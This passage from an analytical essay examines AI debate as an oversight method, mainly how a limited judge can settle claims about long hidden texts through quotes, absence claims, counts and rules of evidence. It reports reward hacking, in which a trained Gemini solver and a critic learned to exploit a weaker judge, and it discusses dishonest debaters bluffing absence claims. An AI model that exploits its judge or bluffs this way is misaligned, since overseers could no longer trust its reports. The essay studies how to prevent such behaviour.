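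The error analysis by Khan and colleagues comes closer to measuring how often quotes can't settle a question. In 26% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes. In 14%, it required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. The most common problem, at 67%, was again that the honest debater chose poor quotes, often when another quote from the story would have clearly settled the question.

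The 26% is a share of errors. The researchers didn't report how many of the questions that judges answered correctly were also hard to support with quotes, so we can't calculate accuracy on such questions. The 26% also represents only about 15 wrong verdicts, from a test of 47 questions. Each question received about ten verdicts in debates, so two questions that were hard to support with quotes could account for all 15.

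In consultancies, 74% of errors occurred because the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. According to Khan and colleagues, a judge who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether the consultant is hiding some or none exists.

Debates in which judges are unsure may be the best ones to set aside. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence in debates without judge interaction, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of these. Pooling the votes of up to six judges raised accuracy to as high as 98%. But if an honest debater fails to find a quote, none of the judges will see it, so more votes on the same debate can't make up for an incomplete search.

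Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of them, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. These tasks used QuALITY, yes-or-no questions about short articles, and difficult science questions with an article that explains the answer. Debate was better than consultancy on all nine tasks. On the three with a hidden article, it was also better than having the judge answer without the article, but not better than letting the judge read it. We are unlikely to learn much about distributed inference from the yes-or-no and science tasks, because the articles are short in the first and state the explanation in the second.

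Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is an easy standard to beat, since half the consultants argue for the wrong answer. They also let a debater or consultant choose which answer to defend. When the chosen answer was wrong, judges were much better at noticing in a debate than in a consultancy.

### How many questions concern exceptions, numbers or interpretation

Pang and colleagues sorted a random sample of 500 questions by the kind of reasoning they require. A question can belong to more than one category, and the researchers sorted them without reading the full texts. If the 251 hard questions in the sample are typical, we can estimate how many of each kind the debate experiments contained:

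| Kind of reasoning | Hard questions in the sample | Share | Expected in 154 debates by Michael and colleagues | Expected in 47 questions used by Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions ("not" or "except") | 13 | 5.2% | 8 | 2 |
| Numbers | 5 | 2.0% | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretation or symbolism | 76 | 30.3% | 47 | 14 |

These estimates are rough because both experiments used only the science fiction stories and filtered the questions further. They still show that we could learn little from the results about absence or counting. An accuracy of 84% based on eight debates would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

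Even questions about exceptions rarely require a debater to prove an absence. In slides about *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2022) give the example "What isn't a reason for narrator to be so skeptical of Gorb?" Two of the four options are that Gorb looked just like a human and that he was asking for too much money. Suppose the right answer is the money, which played no part in the narrator's doubts, and a dishonest debater defends the answer about Gorb's looks. The honest debater only has to quote the narrator doubting Gorb because he looks human. That quote rules out the dishonest debater's answer, and the judge knows that one of the two answers must be right.

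The two-answer format has the same effect on the hospital report. If the question is which topic the report fails to mention, fire safety or catering, one quote about catering proves that the answer is fire safety. But an honest debater has nothing to quote if the question is whether the report mentions fire safety at all and the answer is no. An experiment has to use the second kind of question to test absence claims.

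Questions about numbers can also be easier than they look. One asks how many caves two characters had travelled through before they crashed. If the story states the number, one quote is enough. If it doesn't, and the choice is between three caves and five, quotes showing that they travelled through five different caves rule out three. The question is difficult when the lower number is right, because the honest debater must then show that they travelled through no other caves.

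Knowing that one answer is correct also helps the judge. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges had to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as right, and all participants knew how the writers had produced the questions. A real official can't assume that either debater is right.

The 30% of hard questions that involve interpretation seem more relevant to tone. But many ask about a character's feelings, such as "How does Barker view his own film?", and a single remark by the character might reveal those, unlike the attitude of a whole text. Pang and colleagues suggested that writers could ask about the summary or lesson of a text, so some questions probably concern themes, but they don't count these questions separately.

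Researchers also filtered out questions on which readers disagreed. Pang et al. dropped questions that most readers found ambiguous or on which no answer had a majority. Michael et al. and Khan et al. kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. This filtering makes sense when researchers need a reliable answer key, but it removes questions like whether the hospital report is critical overall, on which careful readers might split 60 to 40.

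*L-Eval* (2023), a later test of models on long texts, supports the view that QuALITY questions mostly have local answers. It took 202 questions about 20 of the QuALITY stories and reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to answer most QuALITY questions. To test understanding of the whole text, it added questions such as who speaks the longest piece of dialogue and how many sentences the story has. A program could count the sentences, and a debate about the longest piece of dialogue would also be easy to settle, because quoting a longer speech refutes a false answer.

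Pang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. They extracted up to 300 words from each text by choosing the sentences most similar to the right answer. With these extracts, their best model scored 78.3%, about 15 points below people who had read the whole text. But a model from 2021 may have misunderstood good extracts, and similarity to the answer is a crude way to choose them. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges scored 88% with quotes that debaters had chosen and explained, so the later assessment seems more accurate.

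### Criticism that the judge can check

More recent work has used stronger models but no hidden text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, tests debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposes a solution, and another copy of it decides whether to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The paper compares debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. Because the proposer chooses its own answer, this is a fairer comparison than consultancy with a randomly assigned answer.

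The study scored judges by macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions. To find out why debate helped only some of them, the researchers also examined how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
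| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

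In a debate about a hidden text, the first condition is easy to meet, because a critic who has read the hospital report should know far more about it than a judge who hasn't. Whether the second is met depends on the claim. The judge can check a counter-quote by reading the passage, but if the critic says he searched the whole report and found nothing, even a conscientious judge has only the critic's word for it.

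Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When debates on the three successful pairings ended after that message, judges gave the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The critic also needs only one message to present a counter-quote. But if the critic is the one claiming that something is absent from the text, the proposer needs a turn to answer, so removing replies to save time would be a mistake.

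The researchers hypothesize that debate might also help when evidence is scattered, for example when one section of a text contradicts another, but their experiments don't test this.

### What remains untested

In their main results, Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues report one accuracy figure per format, covering all questions. Kenton and colleagues compare tasks, judges and formats. None of these results gives separate accuracy figures for questions about exceptions, numbers and interpretation. Khan and colleagues report how much accuracy varied across questions, but they don't sort the questions by type.

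Reusing the existing debates would not help much, because there are too few of each type. If judges were right 84% of the time on ordinary questions and 70% on absence claims, an experiment would need about 140 debates of each type for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Michael and colleagues collected 154 debates between people in total.

A direct test of absence claims could keept most of their procedure, with a yes-or-no question about whether a story ever mentions a particular thing. Half the stories would mention it once, sometimes in different words. The proportion of these mentions that opponents quote would measure d. Judges already write down a probability after each round, so the researchers could also check whether judges raise it by the right amount when an opponent has a turn and quotes nothing.

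No experiment has yet tested counts by having debaters state subtotals and the judge check a single disputed passage. Debaters in the experiments described above wrote free text and did not have to commit to intermediate results, so their successes and failures are weak evidence about commit and challenge. That method could work much better than free debate or run into problems that free debate avoids.

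To test debate on claims about tone, researchers would need questions on which readers disagree, and a survey of people who had read the whole text as the standard for judging answers. Ought's experiment with film reviews included some claims about a reviewer's attitude but allowed only quotes as rebuttals. To test distributed inference, researchers could hold debates about the NoCha pairs that readers said require the whole book. There are about 58 of these, enough for a first look but too few for a precise comparison with pairs that need only a sentence or two.

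The texts would also have to be longer. The stories in the debates by Michael and colleagues averaged about 6,300 tokens. An AI judge could easily read a story of that length in full, and would get better results than from a debate. Debate is more useful for the official with ten thousand pages, because she can't read everything herself, but an honest debater is also more likely to overlook something in that much text than in a short story.

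## Rules for protocols and judges

If a debater could have shown a quote but didn't, the judge should count that against them. This rule applies to the claimant when the claim is that something is in the text, and to the opponent when the claim is that something is missing. The table applies the rule to the hospital report, assuming that the opponent still had a turn and enough quote budget to show the quote.

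| Claim | Who must show what | What the judge reads | Verdict if nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report records a broken lift | Claimant quotes one passage | That passage | Rejected |
| The report never mentions fire safety | Opponent quotes one mention | That passage | Accepted, with a probability that depends on how well the opponent searches |
| At least 23 passages record a complaint | Claimant lists 23 passages, opponent disputes one | The disputed passage | Rejected if there is no list, accepted if nobody disputes it |
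| Exactly 23 passages record a complaint | Claimant labels every passage or gives subtotals, opponent disputes one | The disputed passage | Rejected if there are no labels or subtotals, accepted if nobody disputes them |
| The report is critical, by a weighted sum | The person asking sets the weights, claimant rates every passage, opponent disputes one rating | The disputed passage | Undetermined if there are no weights, otherwise as for a count |
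| The report is critical, as readers understand it | Claimant quotes the passages that create the effect, or cites a survey of readers | Those passages or the survey | Undetermined |
| The manager is to blame, because of three facts | Claimant quotes the facts, opponent quotes anything that overturns them | All these quotes | Rejected if the facts are missing, accepted for now if the opponent has no answer |
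| The manager is to blame, because of 40 clues | Claimant lists the clues, opponent disputes some, both agree beforehand what a clue is worth | A few disputed clues | Undetermined if there is no agreed value |

### Settling the kind of claim in advance

Before the debate, the judge can ask the claimant which passages would prove her right and what sort of passage would prove her wrong. For the claim about the lift, she can answer the first question with a passage number, but for the one about fire safety she can answer only the second, for example with "any passage about alarms, exits, extinguishers or fire doors". Her answer shows which row of the table applies. It also settles whether propped-open fire doors count before anyone quotes a passage about them.

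The software should lock a debater's answer. In the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, a writer who had no quote about bounty hunters replied that the story implied them. If the answer had been locked, the judge could have ruled on whether the story mentions bounty hunters and treated the implication as a separate claim.

Many claims belong to more than one row of the table. "The report covers only catering and buildings" sounds like a description, but it includes an absence claim, that the report covers no other subject. A dishonest debater will prefer this wording because she can quote a passage on catering and one on buildings as if they proved the whole claim. The judge has to split it into three claims and apply the table to each. This takes time, so it is worth doing only for claims that could change the verdict.

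### A last reply, with context

The opponent should always get one more turn after the last new claim, with some quote budget left for it, so that debaters don't save absence claims for their closing statements. If the software reserves 250 characters of the opponent's budget for each absence claim, a debater who makes a dozen of them ties up 3,000 characters, so the rules also need to cap the number of such claims.

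The last reply can contain a new claim. Bob might quote passage 58 about the regional board and add that nothing else in the report qualifies it. Alice would need another turn to answer that claim. To avoid an endless exchange, the last reply should contain only quotes and passage numbers.

Bob can mislead the judge by quoting a fragment. Suppose Alice claims that the report never criticises the nurses, and he replies with "nurses ignored patients' calls". The full sentence is "We found no truth in the rumour that nurses ignored patients' calls." Alice therefore needs the right to show the text around a quote, even after the last reply.

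If the context Alice adds to Bob's quotes counts against her budget, Bob can use it up by quoting misleading fragments. If it counts against his, she can use his up by adding pages of harmless context. It seems better to count it against neither budget and accept that the judge will have more to read. But a debater who has used up her budget could then present new evidence as context, so added text should be exempt only if it comes from the same passage as the quote and changes how the quote reads.

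This limit excludes corrections that appear elsewhere in the report, which US federal courts also allow. Under Rule 106 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), when one side introduces a statement, the other may require the court to hear any other part of it, or any other statement, that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". Since 2023, this has applied even if the added text would normally be inadmissible as hearsay (a statement made outside the trial). Committee papers from the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025) describe earlier rulings that a party who misleads by presenting part of a statement loses the right to object to the rest.

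A debate could follow the same principle by letting Bob add a distant passage immediately, and counting it against Alice's budget, if the judge finds her quote misleading. For example, Bob could add passage 58 to correct the impression that passage 9 gives of the manager. But the judge would have to decide what fairness requires without having read the report, so he could easily get it wrong.

### Searching by word and reading at random

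A word-search tool completely settles a claim that an exact word never appears. For a claim about a subject, a search is only evidence.

Suppose 80% of lone mentions of fire safety use an obvious word. The opponent would find all of those and half of the rest, or 90% in total. If the opponent stays silent, a judge who started at even odds should be 91% confident that there is no mention. If the judge then searches for the obvious words himself and gets no hits, his confidence should stay at 91%, because the opponent would already have found anything that search could find. The search is more useful when the judge doesn't trust the opponent at all, because a search without hits would then raise his confidence from 50% to 83%.

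Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, gave AI models a similar tool, which let them search files for words and their variants, then read short stretches around the hits. One test hides a sentence in up to about 500,000 tokens of unrelated essays. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol found the sentence every time with the tool, compared with 60% and 80% of the time, respectively, when they read the whole text at once. Belcak and colleagues attribute this to the question and the hidden sentence sharing words or common synonyms.

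Without this overlap, the tool can mislead. If the report's only mention of fire safety is the remark about untested smoke alarms, a dishonest debater can invite the judge to search for "fire" and find nothing. The opponent should therefore choose the search terms. The tool should also return only passage numbers and the number of hits. If it showed the surrounding text, either debater could search for a word like "unacceptable" to show the judge more text than the quote budget allows.

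The judge can also have the software pick passages at random, as he would when estimating a count. This is particularly useful against selective quotation. If a report has either 60 harsh passages and four kind ones or the reverse, going by the majority of three random passages would give him the right answer about 99% of the time. Three passages would help little if 26 were kind and 20 critical, or if he had to judge irony that depends on a whole chapter.

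Random reading also reduces debaters' control over what else the judge learns, and Holland and colleagues describe that control as a problem. But a dishonest debater who expects a random check will choose a falsehood that depends on a single passage, because the check will probably miss that passage.

### When the judge should decline to decide

A verdict of "undetermined" is more useful if it comes with a reason. If nobody has set the weights for a claim about tone, the official can set them and ask again. If nobody has measured how well opponents find mentions, she can pay for a full reading. If readers of the whole text disagree, more reading won't help, and she should report the disagreement.

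A little evidence suggests that judges know when to decline to rule. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* finds that high-confidence judgements after a debate are more reliable than others. Khan and colleagues likewise got more accurate results by discarding low-confidence verdicts. But confidence is a poor guide when a judge doesn't realise that an opponent's search was incomplete, so the judge should also apply the table.

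Allowing an undetermined verdict leaves some questions unanswered, and debaters may try to prevent an answer. Suppose a win is worth one point, a loss nothing and an undetermined verdict half a point to each side. A debater with a 10% chance of winning then gains by confusing the judge. If an undetermined verdict is worth nothing to either side, a losing debater gains nothing by confusing the judge but also loses nothing, and can still deprive an honest opponent of a win.

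One remedy is to allow "undetermined" only for reasons that don't depend on the judge's state of mind, such as missing weights or an untested search. If the judge can't follow the argument, he should rule against the debater with the burden of proof. This is harsh on some honest debaters with complicated cases, but it gives them a reason to explain those cases in steps the judge can check.

### What training would reward

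*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines the use of verdicts as rewards. When developers use verdicts this way, the judge's defaults also shape what models learn to say. Suppose a judge accepts every claim that quotes can't settle unless the opponent refutes it. If the opponent catches 90% of false claims that something is absent from the text, the judge accepts each such claim 10% of the time. If a debater makes twelve of them and the opponent's misses are independent, the judge accepts at least one 72% of the time.

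If refuted claims carry no penalty, training will reward making many of them. Suppose a surviving claim earns one point and a refuted one loses c points. A false claim then earns 1 − d − dc on average, where d is the chance that the opponent finds and shows the mention that refutes it. Bluffing lowers a debater's expected score when c is more than (1 − d)/d, which is about 0.11 for d = 0.9 and 1 for d = 0.5. As with silence, the judge should use the lower d that applies when debaters choose what to deny.

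Accepting by default also rewards opponents for searching thoroughly, so d may rise during training. But it can't reward anyone for finding a passage that both debaters overlook. If one model plays both sides, it may keep making false claims about passages it can't find.

Suppose judges reject every claim that lacks a quote. Alice truthfully says that the report never mentions fire safety, and Bob says that it does. If the judge rejects Alice's claim because she has no quote, Bob wins without quoting anything either. Rejecting absence claims by default therefore means accepting, without evidence, that the text mentions the thing in dispute. A model trained this way would learn not to report gaps, such as a drug trial's failure to measure side effects, and to offer quotes even when they don't answer the question.

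Neither accepting nor rejecting claims by default works for tone. If Alice says the report is critical and Bob says it is favourable, the judge can't accept both claims without contradiction, and rejecting both leaves no winner. The table avoids these problems for absence claims by putting the burden of proof on the debater who could have a supporting quote.

A model can quickly learn to exploit its judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. When the model presented its solutions without an opponent, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers.

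They then trained the same model to play a critic as well. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, slightly above the 72.6% reached without a critic and below the 77.3% reached when training used the right answers directly. It then stayed near that peak instead of falling. The model learned to exploit an even weaker judge faster, but giving the solver an extra turn to answer the critic made up for this.

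The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but sometimes kept the critic from explaining itself properly. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will probably exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

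The judge in this experiment saw the whole solution, so the results don't show what models would learn to claim about a hidden text. The results are still a reason to limit how much argument the judge reads. The limit shouldn't apply to a list of 64 labels, because the judge reads only the disputed entry.

### Judging a reply by what the opponent chose

A judge who can read very little can also learn from a debater's choice of quote. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a case where five facts each support one of two answers, and a listener wants to know which answer most of them support. Two debaters know all five facts. They can't lie, and each may present only facts that support his own side. The listener can hear only two facts in total.

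In hospital terms, suppose the report passes or fails each of five wards. Alice says that most wards failed, Bob says that most passed, and the judge may read two ratings. There are 32 possible combinations of ratings, which the model weights equally. The table shows how many of them lead to a wrong verdict:

| Who speaks | Rule | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | She wins by showing any two failed wards | 10 |
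| Alice alone | She wins by showing two failed wards among wards 1–3, or by showing that 4 and 5 both failed | 4 |
| Both at once | Best possible rule | 5 |
| Alice, then Bob | Best possible rule | 3 |

The best rule specifies which of Bob's replies win. If Alice shows that ward 1 failed, Bob wins only by showing that ward 2 passed. If she shows that ward 2 failed, he must show that ward 3 or 5 passed. For ward 3, he must show that ward 4 passed; for ward 4, ward 2 or 5; and for ward 5, ward 1 or 4. Under this rule, the judge is wrong in 3 of 32 cases (9.4%). Alice wrongly wins when only wards 1 and 2 failed or only wards 3 and 4 failed, and she wrongly loses when only wards 1, 3 and 5 failed.

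The judge can learn from which ward Bob chooses, even though any reply literally shows only one failed ward and one passed ward. Suppose Alice shows that ward 1 failed and Bob answers with ward 3. Bob would have won by showing that ward 2 passed, so ward 2 must have failed. Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) calculate in an earlier version of the paper that, if both debaters play well, Alice is then right with probability 75%. If Bob had answered with ward 2, the probability would be only 20%.

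People seem to reason in a similar way. In one survey, the opponent cites an expert who found one television channel better on Tuesday. The respondent can answer that the same expert preferred the other channel on Wednesday, or that the expert preferred it on Thursday. The two days are equally informative, but about 69% of 58 students considered Wednesday the stronger reply. Choosing Thursday suggests that the expert preferred the first channel on Wednesday.

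A judge of tone could use this reasoning. Suppose debaters must answer a quote with one from the same chapter whenever they can. If Alice quotes a harsh passage about nursing and Bob replies with a passage about the garden, he probably found nothing kind about nursing. This inference is weaker than in the model because Bob may have overlooked a passage. It also depends on the rule being announced beforehand. Otherwise, Bob may have chosen the garden passage because he thought it was his best quote.

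Simple rules can also perform badly. The 2000 version considers five cities, two of them in the Far East, with a rule that a reply must come from the same region. That rule produces seven wrong verdicts out of 32, more than the best rule for one speaker. A rule that replies must come from the same chapter would need testing before anyone relied on it.

Glazer and Rubinstein also point out that a different kind of move eliminates the errors. In the hospital example, Alice names three wards that she says failed, and Bob wins only if he shows that one of them passed. The judge reads at most one rating and is never wrong. This is the simplest form of commit and challenge. Even the best rule makes mistakes when debaters can only quote, so a judge does better by letting them make claims they haven't proved, as long as the opponent can refute them.

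### How US courts treat gaps and summaries

The House Judiciary Committee's text also contains two rules about missing records. Rule 803(7) lets a party use the absence of an entry in an organisation's routine records as evidence that something didn't happen, if the organisation regularly recorded matters of that kind. The other side can block this by showing that the source or the circumstances make the record untrustworthy.

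Concluding that something didn't happen because a text doesn't mention it goes further than claiming that the text doesn't mention it. If the hospital logs every fire and the log has no entry for May, that is good evidence that there was no fire in May. But if the inspection report never mentions fire safety, the inspectors may have had no concerns, or they may not have looked. An official who successfully argues in a debate that the report never mentions fire safety still has to ask whether inspectors normally write about it.

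Rule 803(10) allows testimony or a certificate that a "diligent search" failed to find a public record. In a criminal case, a prosecutor who intends to use a certificate must give written notice at least 14 days before trial, and the defendant normally has seven days to object. The person who searched must therefore vouch for the search, and the other side has time to question it. In a debate, an opponent who finds no mention could likewise submit his search terms and the software's record of which passages he opened. He could still open every passage without reading it properly, so the judge would also need tests of whether he finds planted mentions.

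Rule 1006 is the closest equivalent to a labelled list. A party may use a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of writings that are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The party must make the originals available to the other side and produce them if the court orders it. The rules' original drafters, in a note reproduced on Casemine's *Fed. R. Evid. 1006* page, call such summaries "the only practicable means" of presenting the contents to a judge and jury. Since December 2024, the rule has stated that the summary can be evidence even if nobody has introduced the originals.

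Alice's list of 64 labels would meet these conditions, since Bob has the whole report and the judge can open any disputed passage. Her general impression that the report is critical would not, because Bob would have no entry to check. Rule 107 makes a similar distinction. A chart that only helps the jury understand an argument isn't evidence and normally stays out of the jury room.

Under Rule 301, a presumption in a civil case can require a party to produce evidence to rebut it, but it does not shift the burden of persuasion. A debate judge can do the same when Alice claims that the report never mentions fire safety. He can expect Bob to produce a counter-quote, and still require Alice's claim to be more probable than not if Bob fails.

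These rules are weak precedents for debates between AI systems. They mostly govern what evidence a court may hear and leave open how much it should count. They also operate in courts, which can punish a witness who lies under oath.

### A judge that reads everything

An AI judge might not need quotes, because it could read the whole text. Ten thousand pages of 500 words each come to about 6.7 million tokens. Belcak and colleagues list a price of $4 per million tokens of new input for GPT 5.6 Sol, so reading all the pages once would cost about $27, plus the cost of the model's output. The text is several times longer than the model can take in at once, but the model can read it in pieces and keep notes.

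Belcak and colleagues tested whether models can work with long inputs while seeing only a little at a time. They stored each input as files. The models searched these, read at most 8,000 characters per command and summarised their progress when they approached a limit of 16,000 tokens. The table compares this with giving the models the full input:

| Test | Opus 4.5, full input | Opus 4.5, searching | GPT 5.6 Sol, full input | GPT 5.6 Sol, searching |
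|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, questions on long texts | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| LOONG, questions across several documents | 70.1% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| AA-LCR, reasoning across reports | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| BABILong, facts scattered in books | 67.1% | 92.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |
| Counting-Stars, all 32 marked numbers right | 65.1% | 81.2% | 76.6% | 81.2% |

Searching did better in every comparison except one, where the difference was tiny. But the models didn't read everything, and the amount they read hardly grew with the length of the document. Belcak and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions needed little of the text. The tests are therefore poor evidence of whether searching can find a mention in unexpected words or judge the tone of a whole report. Even when the models had to collect 32 marked numbers, both got at least one wrong in almost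 a fifth of the tasks. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out tasks for which a long context helps.

GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy with the full story in the experiment by Khan and colleagues suggests that the objection is still largely right when the judge is an AI system with access to the text. Withholding the text from such a judge seldom makes sense outside research. Debaters could still help by pointing the judge to passages it has misread, since a model that reads everything can overlook a mention or miscount, as an opponent can. A judge with the full text can also check an absence claim itself and treat the opponent's silence as a second piece of evidence.

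The quote limit matters more when a person has to decide. If an AI system reads the ten thousand pages and tells the official what they contain, she hears from one expert whose work she can't check, as in consultancy. If a second system looks for errors in the first one's report and has to show her the passages, the process is a debate again, and the quotes have to be short.

The limit on quotes can also keep a text confidential. For example, the official may have no right to see the patient records behind the hospital report, while two approved systems may read them and release a few lines. Raising the limit would then defeat its purpose, and she can't settle an absence claim by reading the records herself. Someone with access would have to run the test with planted mentions for her.
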